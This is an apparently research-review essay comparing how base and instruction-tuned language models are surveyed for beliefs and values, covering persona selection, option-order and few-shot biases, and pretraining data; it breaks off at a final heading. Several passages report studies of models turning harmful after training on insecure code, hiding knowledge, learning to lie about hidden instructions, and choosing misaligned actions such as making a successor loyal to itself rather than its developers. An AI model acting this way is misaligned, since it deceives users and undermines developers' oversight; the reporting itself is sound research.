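Post-training makes one character the default, and the persona selection model is a theory of how. Marks and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, say that many others had discussed the idea before them and that their aim was to name it and discuss the evidence. Pretraining gives the model a repertoire of characters, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. The forum version of *the persona selection model* describes each training example, a prompt *x* with a response *y*, as evidence about what the assistant is like. With *c* for a possible character, this is an application of Bayes' rule:

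$$p(c\mid x,y)\propto p(c)\,p(y\mid x,c)$$

Training raises the probability of characters likely to give the trained response and lowers that of the rest. One experiment trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it began answering other questions as if it were the nineteenth century, saying for instance that the United States has 38 states. Made-up numbers show how this rule would explain the result. Suppose the model initially assigns 99% probability to the assistant being a present-day writer, who would use an archaic name 1% of the time, and 1% to it being a nineteenth-century writer, who would use one 90% of the time. One training example raises the probability of the nineteenth-century writer to about 48%, and a second raises it to about 99%.

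In another experiment, researchers trained models to insert security flaws into code that users had requested for ordinary purposes, and the models began expressing a wish to harm people. Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users' requests explicitly asked for insecure code. The theory explains this well, because writing insecure code on request isn't a sign of bad character in a programmer. Researchers have also found internal evidence for the theory. A direction in models' states tracks how assistant-like the current character is, and the same direction already exists in the base versions.

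If the theory is right, post-training can change a model's opinions on subjects that the training data never mentions. For example, training a model on responses that sound like a cautious professional would also make it more likely to express the political views such a person would probably hold.

A commenter on the forum version objected that the theory could have explained the opposite results just as easily. The commenter argued that most people who write insecure code are badly trained rather than malicious, so the theory would also have seemed right if the models had stayed benign. A co-author of the post replied that the code in the experiment looked deliberately harmful. The commenter still disagreed about the code but conceded that the bird names are harder to dismiss. The objection is fair for much of the evidence, because the theory was fitted to it afterward. Successful predictions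 made in advance would be more convincing.

The theory allows that the model sometimes writes as something other than the assistant. Claude Opus 4.6 continued the words "Please write me a poem about cats" as part of a computer file when they were given without a chat template. Studies that give base and tuned models the same raw text may therefore not elicit the assistant character at all. But leaving out the template doesn't restore the base model's preferences. Marks and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 continue a user's message in which a coin flip decides between a task the model likes and one it dislikes. In one version, it continued with the side for the liked task 88% of the time and with the other side 1% of the time. Its base model gave each side about 50% on average.

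Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains. They imagine a model that simulates Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. If developers train the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics, it might learn to answer those questions as Bob. Neither character would be lying, but the model would deny knowing something it could have answered as Alice. A researcher who questioned only Bob would miss this.

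### Whether post-training only narrows the output

Grief-Albert and colleagues found that post-trained models gave much less varied survey answers than their base models, and suggested two possible explanations. One is that a tuned model asked to answer as a Republican answers as the assistant playing a Republican, so every answer comes from the same character. The other, simpler one is that post-training concentrates probability on fewer outputs, with no character involved.

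We could distinguish pure narrowing from the selection of a character by how each changes a base model's answers. Suppose the answers to a question split 50%, 30% and 20%. Pure narrowing might raise each share to the fourth power and rescale, which gives 87%, 11% and 2% and keeps the answers in the same order. Selecting a character could instead make the 20% answer the most common if it suits the assistant, and should also shift answers on other subjects in ways that fit the same character.

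The coin-flip result is evidence against pure narrowing, since concentrating a 50–50 split leaves it at 50–50. But that experiment covers only one model from one developer. Grief-Albert and colleagues leave open what causes the loss of variety in surveys. Raising the sampling temperature didn't restore the variety, so a simple sharpening of the probabilities is a less likely explanation. That doesn't show that a character is responsible, because training could also favour particular answers, one question at a time, without forming a character.

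### Three difficult cases

Suppose a base model gets the start of a thread on a flat-earth forum and continues with a post arguing that the horizon always looks level. In this context, the model gives "the Earth is flat" a high probability and writes text that asserts it. Given the start of an astronomy textbook, the same model will probably write the opposite. Because the claim changes with the document, the belief in the forum post is best attributed to the imagined poster. To find out whether the model also represents the truth, a researcher could apply a probe to "the Earth is flat" in both documents. If the probe classifies the sentence as false both times, the model probably represents the shape of the Earth separately from the poster's opinion. If the classification changes, the probe may be tracking what the writer of each document thinks.

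An instruction-tuned model, asked whether abortion should be legal, might say that thoughtful people disagree and that it doesn't take sides. Its stated opinion is then neutral, but it may still lean one way when made to choose between two options, or give better help with an essay for one side than for the other. If sampled 100 times, it might decline every time, so its answers wouldn't match the spread of opinion in a divided public.

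Marks and colleagues warn against training a model to say it doesn't know its hidden instructions when it could truthfully say it can't share them, because the false claim fits a character who is willing to lie. By the same reasoning, training a model to say it has no view on abortion could produce a character that has a view and hides it. This is only a prediction, and the model may equally have no leaning at all. A survey should treat declining to answer as its own category, because scoring it at the midpoint of the scale would record it as a moderate opinion.

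The last case is a model whose answer flips when the options change places. Ma and colleagues list reordering the options among the usual checks, along with paraphrasing the question and adding typos. Here are two invented models answering the question about compulsory voting:

| | "Yes" listed first | "Yes" listed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A, probability of yes | 70% | 30% | 50% |
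| Model B, probability of yes | 80% | 40% | 60% |

Both models change their answers when the options are reordered, so neither has a belief or value in the sense that requires consistent answers. But Model A's answers depend entirely on position, while Model B seems to lean towards yes, although position affects its answers just as much. Smolin and Wilder's weaker models resembled Model B, since the framing of a decision shifted their answers without hiding the underlying quantity. Whether Model B's leaning is real depends on whether it also appears when the question is paraphrased and when the model answers in free text. A researcher who asked only once, with "yes" listed first, would have recorded the same opinion for both models.

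## The argument for questioning the instruction-tuned model

The usual argument for questioning an instruction-tuned model is that a measurement needs an answer to the question asked, and a base model given only the question often doesn't provide one. Solved examples in the prompt can elicit an answer, but they also bias it. An instruction-tuned model answers without examples, in a form researchers can score, and it is the model people use. The evidence is stronger for some of these claims than for others, and which model people use matters only for some research questions.

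### Why a measurement needs an answer

Suppose a researcher gives a base model the question about compulsory voting 100 times. Ninety of the continuations are further questions or forum chatter, and of the ten that answer, seven say yes. Ten answers are too few to tell 70% support from 50%, since the standard error is about 14 points. The ten may also be unrepresentative. Pages on which an answer directly follows a question might come mostly from debating sites, for example, where one side could be more active. Survey researchers face the same problem when most people don't return a questionnaire.

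To find out which position a model takes when someone asks it, a researcher needs the model to answer. Some other measurements don't need an answer. For example, comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two statements can reveal knowledge that it fails to state. *The LALA Benchmark* (Foster, McGillivray and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier finding by Hu and Levy that models recognised grammatical distinctions more reliably than they answered explicit questions about them.

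### How base models respond to a bare question

In October 2026, Liu and colleagues reported testing three base models, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3-8B-Base and OLMo-2-7B, on multiple-choice questions from OpinionQA, a collection based on Pew surveys. Each question had two to five numbered options, and the researchers counted the option whose number had the highest next-token score as the model's answer. In every set of questions, each model chose the first option at least 94.9% of the time. Liu and colleagues concluded that these outputs can't be read as value preferences, and left them out of their experiments on how the mix of opinions in training data shapes a model's values.

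If a survey lists "strongly agree" first, such a model seems to agree strongly with everything. The standard remedy is to ask each question with the options in different orders and average the results. Take a model that picks the first of two options 95% of the time. It says yes 95% of the time when "yes" comes first and 5% of the time when it comes second, so its balanced score is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.95+0.05)=0.50$$

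The model gets this score on every yes-or-no question, whether it concerns compulsory voting or the shape of the Earth, because its answers don't depend on what is asked. The score can be mistaken for an evenly divided opinion.

Balancing the order of the options keeps the bias from favouring either answer, but it can also hide a real leaning. Suppose a model would say yes 70% of the time if order had no effect (odds of 7 to 3). Suppose also that the bias multiplies the odds of whichever option comes first by 19, so that a model with no leaning would pick the first option 95% of the time. The model then says yes 97.8% of the time when "yes" comes first and 10.9% when it comes second, which averages to 54% rather than 70%.

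Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, studied this on a larger scale. They put 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a yearly survey by the US Census Bureau, to 43 models with between 110 million and 175 billion parameters. They listed the options under letters and compared the next-token probabilities of the letters. To describe how evenly a model spread its answers over *k* options, they used normalised entropy:

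$$H=-\frac{1}{\log k}\sum_{a=1}^{k}p_a\log p_a$$

Normalised entropy is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has the same share. For people's answers, it varies greatly between questions. People split almost evenly on the question about sex, while nearly everyone answers no when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each base model's entropy was much the same for every question, and larger models tended to have higher entropy. All the models favoured the option labelled A, most strongly those with a few billion parameters or fewer.

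Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then averaged each model's answers over all orders of the options, or over a large sample where there were too many to test. The base models' normalised entropy was now close to 1 on every question, so their answers were spread almost evenly across the options.

Base models could still have leanings. Small leanings barely lower normalised entropy, and a 60–40 split still scores 0.97. Census questions also ask for personal facts, such as sex and income, which a language model doesn't have. A uniform distribution over the answers to those questions is therefore weak evidence about its values.

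The result does undermine a common way of deciding whose opinions a model shares. Researchers compare a model's answers with those of different groups, and one measure of the distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

$$\text{KL}(R\,\|\,C)=\sum_a R_a\log\frac{R_a}{C_a}$$

Here *R* is the model's distribution over the answers and *C* is the group's. Suppose a model with no opinion splits 50–50. Its divergence from a group that splits 55–45 is 0.005, and from a group that splits 90–10 it is 0.51. The model appears to represent the more evenly divided group a hundred times better, although it has ignored the question. Earlier research found that base models best matched lower-income, moderate, and Protestant or Roman Catholic Americans. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues point out that, in the survey used, these groups' answers were the closest to uniform.

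Letting a base model write freely doesn't solve the problem. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) gave people and language models the same short descriptions of situations to rate. The base models gave significantly more invalid responses than the tuned ones and tended to list several options without choosing one. The tuned models' few invalid responses included refusals, for example to make a hiring decision.

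The gap is even wider when the question requires an explanation. Foster and colleagues collected 236 questions about language and literature and had experts mark the answers against an ideal one. One question was what a speaker means by "Drop the lore man", which could be a request to tell the backstory or to leave it out. With no solved examples, the base versions of Ministral 3 14B and DeepSeek V3 scored 2.5% and 2.7% of the available marks, while their post-trained versions scored 34.9% and 40.5%. The prompts and output limits differed between the base and post-trained models, so training may not account for the whole gap. Foster and colleagues believe post-training adds linguistic competence, but a base model that responds with something other than an answer would score close to zero whatever its linguistic competence.

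Base models can answer some questions without examples. Qwen3-8B-Base, one of the three models in Liu and colleagues' check, solved nearly all the maths problems in Munjal and colleagues' lenient test, which gave no examples and accepted free-text answers. Liu and colleagues looked only at the models' scores for the option numbers, so their check shows that this readout fails on these base models, not that the models are unable to answer.

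### How solved examples push the answer

Few-shot prompts are the obvious way to get a base model to answer in the right format, but they can bias its answers. Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) identified two such biases in *Calibrate Before Use*. Majority-label bias favours the answer that appears most often in the examples, and recency bias favours answers near the end of the prompt. They also described common-token bias, which comes from pretraining and favours answers that are frequent in the training text, such as "United States" over "Saint Lucia".

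A prompt might include four answered survey questions before the one about compulsory voting. If their answers run yes, yes, yes, no, majority-label bias favours yes and recency bias favours no. With two of each, neither answer has a majority, but recency bias still favours whichever comes last. A researcher can balance the labels by averaging the results over all six orders of two yeses and two noes, but the opinions in the examples can still suggest a particular kind of respondent.

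Zhao and colleagues proposed a correction called contextual calibration. It estimates how strongly the prompt favours each answer before the model gets the real question, then adjusts the probabilities accordingly. Suppose the prompt's examples alone give yes a probability of 80%, and adding the real question raises it to 88%. Dividing each answer's probability by its starting value gives 0.88 ÷ 0.80 = 1.1 for yes and 0.12 ÷ 0.20 = 0.6 for no. Rescaling these to add up to 100% gives yes 65%, so most of the apparent support for yes came from the prompt. According to *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026), later research showed that such corrections don't deal with every type of label bias.

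*Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* also reports a newer measurement of language models that judge other models' responses, with examples of earlier verdicts in the prompt. When the examples were skewed towards acceptance, the judge accepted far more responses. An equal skew towards rejection had little effect, and the judge's verdicts continued to track human consensus. The proposed explanation is that the judge was already lenient and the accepting examples amplified that leniency. If opinion questions behave the same way, a researcher can't cancel the bias by averaging the answers from a prompt full of yeses and a prompt full of noes, because one prompt may move the answer much more than the other.

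Even an example with no opinion in it can have a large effect on a model's answers. In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) gave models a sample of the answer format, with placeholders such as "Question 1" and "Option 1" followed by "Answer: C". On real opinion questions, C was then the most probable letter for Llama-2-70b-Chat about 85% of the time, compared with 32.1% when the prompt had no example and told the model to start with a single letter. Changing the sample answer to "A/B/C" moved the model's choices towards A and B. Wang and colleagues concluded that few-shot templates don't suit opinion questions.

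Examples can also distort the answers of tuned models, such as Llama-2-70b-Chat, but a tuned model has the advantage that it can usually answer without them. Grief-Albert and colleagues showed that interview transcripts can get a base model to answer, so solved examples aren't the only way.

### A moral survey of tuned models

*Evaluating the Moral Beliefs Encoded in LLMs* (Scherrer, Shi and colleagues, 2023) relies on tuned models' ability to answer directly. It surveys 28 models, all tuned for instructions or dialogue. Each of its 1,367 scenarios describes a situation and two possible actions. In 687, one action is clearly better, such as slowing down for a pedestrian. The other 680 are hard cases. In one, a friend with a gambling addiction is about to lose all their money, and you can freeze their account.

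Scherrer and colleagues asked about each scenario in three ways. The model had to choose A or B, repeat the action it preferred, or answer yes or no when asked whether it preferred one action over the other. They presented the actions in both orders, which made six question forms. They sampled five replies per form in the clear cases and ten in the hard ones. They then used a set of rules to match each reply to an action, allowing for common variations in wording.

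Their main measure is the action likelihood, the total probability of all replies that express a preference for an action:

$$p(a\mid x)=\sum_{s\in c(a)}p(s\mid x)$$

Here *x* is the question, *a* an action, and *c*(*a*) the set of replies *s* that mean the model would choose *a*. Nobody can list every such reply, so Scherrer and colleagues estimated the likelihood of *a* as the share of valid sampled replies that fell in *c*(*a*). Averaging this likelihood over the six question forms gives the marginal action likelihood.

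They measured uncertainty by the entropy of the two actions' likelihoods, in bits, which is 0 if the model always makes the same choice and 1 if it splits evenly. They calculated this for each question form and took the average. For consistency, they measured how far the answers to each form lie from the average over all six:

$$\text{consistency}=1-\frac{1}{6}\sum_{z=1}^{6}\sum_{a}p_z(a)\log_2\frac{p_z(a)}{\bar p(a)}$$

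Here *p<sub>z</sub>* is the distribution for form *z* and *p̄* the average distribution. Consistency is 1 if every form produces the same distribution. These invented models show how the measures work together:

| Invented model | Action 1 likelihood when listed first | Action 1 likelihood when listed second | Marginal likelihood | Average uncertainty | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses at random | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
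| Favours whatever comes first | 95% | 5% | 50% | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| Prefers action 1 | 80% | 80% | 80% | 0.72 | 1.00 |

The first two models both have a balanced score of 50%, but their consistency scores differ. If a survey reports only the average over different orders, readers can't distinguish a model that has no preference between the actions from one that ignores them.

The small number of replies affects these figures. A model that chooses at random will often split five replies 4–1 or 5–0, so its measured uncertainty in the clear cases would average about 0.83 instead of 1. The model would also seem less consistent than it is.

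In the clear cases, most models usually chose the better action. The exceptions were the smallest models. OpenAI's gave confident answers that changed with the question form, while those from Google and BigScience were consistently unsure. In the hard cases, most models were uncertain, but seven had clear preferences, with an average uncertainty equivalent to about an 80–20 split.

Four of those seven (GPT-4, two Claude models and Google's PaLM 2) agreed closely with one another, and every pair's likelihoods had a correlation of at least 0.75 across the hard cases. Their correlations with a separate group, made up mostly of open models tuned on academic tasks, were never above 0.28. Scherrer and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences gave the four models their shared views, but they couldn't test this because they surveyed no base models.

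Scherrer and colleagues' treatment of refusals is harder to defend. Some models declined to answer, so the researchers added an instruction that banned replies beginning with "I cannot" or "As an AI language model". They excluded any remaining invalid replies, and set the likelihood to 50% when a question form had no valid reply. A model that refused every time would therefore look undecided. Invalid answers stayed around 1% for most models, but a few refused much more often in the hard cases.

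### When the first token and the written answer disagree

Scherrer and colleagues scored written replies. Many other researchers score only how probable each option's letter is as the first token. Wang and colleagues object that this often gives a different answer from the one the model writes.

Suppose a tuned model's reply has an 80% chance of starting with "Sure", 4% with C, 3% with A and 2% with B. The first-token readout compares only the option letters, so it returns C. If the model goes on to write "Sure, I would choose A", the readout has recorded an opinion the model never expressed. It also does this when the model refuses to answer.

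Wang and colleagues tested six tuned models on 414 OpinionQA questions about public issues, with the options in ten orders. The answer indicated by the first token differed from the answer in the text 66.2% of the time for Llama-2-7b-Chat and 13.3% for the 70-billion-parameter version. Refusals explained much, but not all, of the mismatch. The smallest Llama model refused up to 51.4% of the questions.

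They repeated the comparison on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, with right and wrong answers. The table also shows how much each model's opinion answers varied across the ten orders under the least restrictive instruction, measured by entropy. Lower entropy means more consistent answers.

| Tuned model | MMLU answers that disagree | MMLU accuracy, text | MMLU accuracy, first token | Opinion variation, text | Opinion variation, first token |
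|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 51.4% | 41.0 | 34.9 | 0.41 | 1.19 |
| Llama-2-13b | 35.3% | 47.6 | 40.2 | 0.43 | 1.14 |
| Llama-2-70b | 13.2% | 55.6 | 53.9 | 0.43 | 0.62 |
| Mistral-7b v0.1 | 15.1% | 52.0 | 51.2 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Mistral-7b v0.2 | 10.2% | 53.6 | 53.2 | 0.58 | 0.74 |
| Mixtral-8x7b | 9.0% | 66.3 | 65.9 | 0.68 | 0.52 |

On MMLU, text answers were more accurate for every model, so they are probably the better guide to what a model knows. On the opinion questions, text answers were also more consistent for every model except Mixtral. Refusals may explain part of this consistency, because a model that refuses a question in all ten orders looks perfectly consistent even though it has given no opinion.

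The natural reply to the objection is to score the text. This preserves the case for tuned models but requires a reliable way to classify their replies. Wang and colleagues found that searching for the option's letter or wording classified 55% of replies correctly, while a Mistral model with no examples or task-specific training classified 35% correctly. The same model reached 96% after training on 80 hand-labelled replies and 99% after training on about 1,000.

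Scoring written answers also makes it harder to treat base and instruction-tuned models alike. *From Retrieval to Weights* (2026) reviews evidence that the mismatch between the first token and the written answer grows as models get worse at following instructions. For models that don't follow instructions at all, the standard method is still to compare the probabilities of the options' full wording, corrected for length. If a researcher uses that method for the base model and written answers for the tuned one, some of the difference between the models may come from the difference in methods.

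### Option order still matters after tuning

Instruction tuning doesn't remove option-order bias. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that tuned models favoured the letter A about as strongly as base models did. The preference persisted when the letter A appeared elsewhere in the list, so the label has an effect separate from its position. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews the evidence and finds that labels matter more than position. It adds that researchers agree the bias is large but disagree about its direction.

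Two recent papers measured how much the order of answer options can affect a survey. *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) reversed the answer scale for respondents simulated with a small tuned model, Phi-3-mini-Instruct. After the answers were converted back, the average response differed by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1. The proposed explanation is the model's small size. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found systematic order effects in every model tested. For two of them, some orders seemed to determine the answer almost regardless of the question, though this result comes from a subset of only 13 questions.

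The order of answer options can change a model's individual answers while barely changing the average. *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) tested a model on questions about social stereotypes that included an "unknown" option. Presenting the options in a single order instead of a balanced set of orders changed the overall rate of choosing "unknown" by only 0.21 percentage points. But on 7.8% of the questions, reordering the options switched the model between "unknown" and a definite answer. A single order could therefore be enough to estimate the overall rate, but not to measure the model's view on a particular question.

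*GYROval* reports that telling a model the order is random, or having it reason before answering, doesn't eliminate the bias. For commercial models that return only text, the only remedy left is to vary the order of the options and average the results. Five options have 120 possible orders, but five rotations are enough to put every option in each position once. Rating scales usually make sense only forwards or backwards, so they need two versions.

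Balancing the order of the answer choices is more informative for tuned models than for base models. In Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' study, the tuned models' balanced answers varied much more from question to question, so the models were responding to something in the questions. That makes them easier to survey, but it doesn't make them a good stand-in for the public. Tuning brought the larger models' answers closer to the census, but all the models' answers remained closer to uniform than to the US population's. Even GPT-4, the closest match, was nearer to the census than to uniform on only 6 of the 25 questions.

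### When the deployed model is the wrong one to study

If someone wants to know what users will read when they ask about compulsory voting, the tuned model is the right one to question. It doesn't matter for this purpose whether its opinion came from web pages or from a few hundred preference judgements. Views shared between models, like those Scherrer and colleagues found in four commercial models, reach users whatever their source.

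The tuned model's answers can mislead a researcher about where an opinion came from. *Analyzing and Correcting Benevolence Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) compared Qwen2.5 base models with tuned versions of the same size, using human survey answers as the reference. Tuning increased the average bias in the models with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, most of all in the largest, and slightly reduced it in the 3-billion-parameter model. The bias therefore seems to enter mainly in post-training, and a researcher who questioned only the tuned models could attribute too much of it to the pretraining text.

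The tuned model is also a poor choice for a developer who plans to train the base model differently, because the opinions that the original developer trained into the tuned version may never appear in the new product. The base model is the relevant one to measure, although its answers to a bare survey may be unusable.

Even when the deployed model is the right one to study, a survey may question it under conditions that users never encounter. Scherrer and colleagues asked each question in a new conversation, while people often ask for advice after describing their situation at length. They also banned refusals, so in some cases the model made a choice where it would have given a user none. Companies can change a model without renaming it, so Scherrer and colleagues recorded when they questioned each one. To measure what users get, a researcher would need to allow and record refusals, include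 some ordinary conversations, and repeat the survey when the model changes.

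## The argument for questioning the base model

Post-training can reverse a base model's leaning, so researchers who want to know what a model absorbed from its training text have good reason to avoid the tuned version. The case for questioning the base model instead depends on three claims: it hasn't learned answers its developer chose, a researcher can get it to answer without supplying the answer, and its answers reflect the model and not only the prompt. All three need qualifying, and the third is the hardest to defend.

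### Developers' choices in the pretraining text

Developers now often train models on instructions before post-training begins. Olmo 3's mid-training, the second stage of its base training, used 100 billion tokens of selected text. According to Ettinger and colleagues, 5 billion of those tokens came from the FLAN collection and 1.1 billion from the supervised tuning data of Tülu 3. The FLAN data alone was about twenty times the amount of training that taught each of the original FLAN models to follow instructions. Ettinger and colleagues replaced the chat markers in the Tülu data with blank lines between messages, so a base model that can't handle a chat template may still have trained on many conversations.

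*OLMo-Detect* (2026) lists 17 billion tokens of FLAN data in the pool for OLMo 2's mid-training, but OLMo-2-7B was one of the base models that nearly always picked the first option in Liu and colleagues' check. Evidently, a base model can learn from responses that developers selected and still be unable to take a multiple-choice survey. Other developers document less. Alibaba has said that Qwen2's pretraining included instruction data and text written by earlier Qwen models, and Google has said that it filtered Gemma 2's pretraining text to reduce unsafe utterances.

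Text from chat models also gets into pretraining data when these models are used to rewrite existing text. *BeyondWeb* (2025) used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to rephrase web pages as new training text, and *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) used an instruction-tuned model to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens. A rewritten page keeps its subject but takes on the tuned model's wording and perhaps some of its caution.

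Some researchers deliberately train the behaviour they want into a model during pretraining. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) describes RefuseWeb, a set of dialogues in which harmful requests get a refusal and an explanation. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports on base models whose pretraining text included regular reflections on safety. Before any fine-tuning, attempts to get harmful completions succeeded 9.89% of the time with an ordinary base model, compared with 2.92% and 1.01% for models trained with two versions of the reflections.

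Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, measured how much the choice of training text can matter. They trained four 6.9-billion-parameter base models that differed only in what their training text contained about AI. Each model then chose between two actions, one of them misaligned, in scenarios such as designing its own successor. The misaligned action served the AI's own ends, for example by making the successor loyal to it rather than to the developers.

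| Training text about AI | Misaligned choices | On questions without matching documents |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about misaligned AIs added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AIs added | 9% | 6% |

The added documents made up only about 1% of the tokens. Tice and colleagues wrote them to match the scenarios used for the first column of results, and the last column shows which effects carried over to other scenarios. Some of the differences remained after identical post-training. With a system prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on ordinary text still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model trained on documents about well-behaved AIs.

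The claim that developers haven't chosen a base model's answers is therefore safe only for some subjects. It is probably true of most base models' answers about compulsory voting. It may well be false for questions about AI or harmful requests, and often only good documentation of the training text could show whether it is true.

### Base models that refuse

Base models refuse some harmful requests, as Du and colleagues found with Llama, although many researchers treat refusal as a product of post-training. In a 2024 experiment, researchers put 100 harmful requests to three base models (Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B) and to a chat model made from each. The prompts presented each request as part of a conversation with an assistant. A reply counted as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "As an AI". On average, the base models refused 48% of the requests and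 the chat models 90%.

Instruction data, filtering or chatbot text on the web could explain the refusals by Qwen and Gemma. They are less likely to explain why LLaMA 1 refused about half the requests, since its training text dates from before ChatGPT. Its refusals were short and blunt, unlike the long moral explanations from its chat version. Steering the base model towards refusal often produced claims that it didn't understand or couldn't help. People write "Sorry, I can't help with that" often enough that a model may learn from ordinary text to predict it as an assistant's reply.

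A base model's refusal is therefore weak evidence of hidden safety training. It also differs somewhat from a tuned model's refusal. In the 2024 experiment, adding the chat model's refusal direction to the internal states of the Qwen and Gemma base models made them refuse more. Du and colleagues tested the reverse transfer on the same two model pairs and found that the base model's direction had only a limited effect on the tuned model.

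### A checkpoint from before the instruction data

Early in 2026, the company Arcee AI released TrueBase for researchers who want a base model without instruction data. According to Arcee AI's *Trinity Large*, most models released as "base" were trained on some instruction data, and TrueBase was trained on none. TrueBase is a snapshot of a model with about 400 billion parameters, taken after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining, before the developers began to lower the learning rate. The same training run produced Trinity-Large-Base, after all 17 trillion tokens, and Trinity-Large-Preview, which has had light post-training. Comparing TrueBase with Trinity-Large-Base would show the overall effect of the later pretraining, and comparing Trinity-Large-Base with Trinity-Large-Preview would show the effect of the post-training.

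A model trained without instruction data can still have been trained on text written by language models. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes a pool of 20 trillion tokens in three phases, for which a data company generated over 8 trillion tokens of synthetic text. Some of that text is web pages turned into question-answer pairs, using methods that build on BeyondWeb. The last two phases together hold only 7 trillion tokens. If all the synthetic text went into the pool, at least a trillion tokens of it must be in the first phase, which produced TrueBase.

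Arcee AI recommends TrueBase for research and probing, but nobody seems to have published a survey of its beliefs or values yet. Older models such as LLaMA 1 are more likely to have been trained without chatbot text, but they are much weaker. Their answers are often incoherent, and a researcher may have trouble telling an odd opinion from a failure to understand the question.

### Getting an answer without supplying one

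Grief-Albert and colleagues showed that interview transcripts let base models answer without solved examples, but a transcript implies a speaker who agreed to an interview and answers politely. Adding a line that gives the participant's party brings in whatever the model associates with that party. *Alignment fine-tuning is character writing* warns that a base model with only a vague persona to go on falls back on crude stereotypes. If the transcript identifies the participant only as a Republican, the survey may therefore measure a caricature.

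Haller, Vamvas and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs*, use real people's answers as the examples, a method they call Questionnaire Modeling. They took a 2023 voting-advice questionnaire that 192 members of the Swiss parliament had completed. Each prompt contains one politician's answers to 60 questions about political issues, followed by a new question about values. The model predicts yes or no, and Haller and colleagues repeat this for all the respondents. The bias score is the average predicted probability of yes minus the share of respondents who really said yes:

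$$\text{bias}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_i(\text{yes})}{p_i(\text{yes})+p_i(\text{no})}-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}A_i$$

Here *n* is the number of respondents, *p<sub>i</sub>* gives the model's probabilities after respondent *i*'s answers, and *A<sub>i</sub>* is 1 if that respondent said yes and 0 if not. If 60% of politicians favoured compulsory voting and the model's predictions averaged 70%, the bias would be +10 points. The examples still influence each prediction, but across the sample their influence is proportional to the views of real people.

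The method produces readable answers. The base models usually didn't have "yes" or "no" among their ten most probable next tokens when given the question alone. With 60 examples, the probability concentrated on those two words, and the Llama base models' bias scores had a standard deviation of only 4 to 5 points across rewordings of the question.

Haller and colleagues also tried examples with random answers. These made the Llama base models' scores about as stable as examples with real answers did, but they also shifted the scores, in one case from one side of zero to the other. Stable scores therefore don't prove that the examples left the model's opinion unchanged. The last example had an especially strong effect. The questions keep their original order, so the same question always comes last. If 70% of the politicians said yes to it, then 70% of the prompts have a yes just before the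 question being tested.

The bias score needs care too. Haller and colleagues report that instruction tuning reversed some biases, for example on whether it is best for a child when one parent stays home full-time. The average probabilities behind two of the scores, which follow from adding each bias to the respondents' actual share, suggest a less dramatic reading:

| Statement | Respondents who agreed | Llama 3.1 70B, base | Llama 3.1 70B, tuned |
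|---|---|---|---|
| A parent at home full-time is best for a child | 30% | 51% | 3% |
| Digitalization brings more opportunities than risks | 89% | 65% | 90% |

The base model stayed fairly close to an even split on both questions, so its bias is positive when most people say no and negative when most say yes, whichever way it leans. The tuned model took a definite position on each. The change of sign on parenting therefore reflects a move from near-indifference to a confident no, rather than a reversal of opinion.

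A fixed scaffold, the same introductory text for every model, can use examples that contain no opinions. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (Spangher, Ho and colleagues, 2026) used one when testing whether seven matched pairs of base and instruction-tuned models could judge if texts met criteria such as "joke ends with surprise". Each prompt began with six worked examples, two for each of three mechanical rules, with one text meeting the rule and one breaking it. The rules appeared nowhere else in the study. With this scaffold, every base model put at least 99% of its next-token probability on yes or no.

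The scaffold also changed the tuned models' results. For the six pairs with both readings, agreement between the tuned model's scaffold and chat-format results ranged from 0.55 to 0.87, where 1 is perfect agreement. Qwen2.5-14B did better than Qwen2.5-7B on a check of general ability in chat format but worse under the scaffold. Spangher and colleagues also classified each criterion by how agreement on it grows as models become more capable. Adding the base models' results changed 319 of these classifications, while adding the tuned models' scaffold results instead changed 430. Changing the prompt format therefore affected the results at least as much as adding base models did.

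Researchers can instead train a base model only on the answer format. Tice and colleagues came close to this when they added a billion tokens of multiple-choice questions to mid-training so that their models would recognise the test format. All four models were trained on the same questions, so the questions can't explain the differences between the models, but they may have moved all four in the same direction. Exam questions have right answers, and a model trained on so many of them may learn to pick whatever an examiner would mark correct.

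A smaller amount of neutral material would probably be safer. Kung and Peng's small model learned from a single item per task to use the permitted labels almost every time. A few hundred questions like "Does the word 'table' contain the letter b?", half of them with the answer no, might prepare a base model for a yes-or-no survey without teaching it any politics. Response tuning is a worse choice because the responses also teach the model an assistant's manner and possibly its opinions.

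### Whose answer it is

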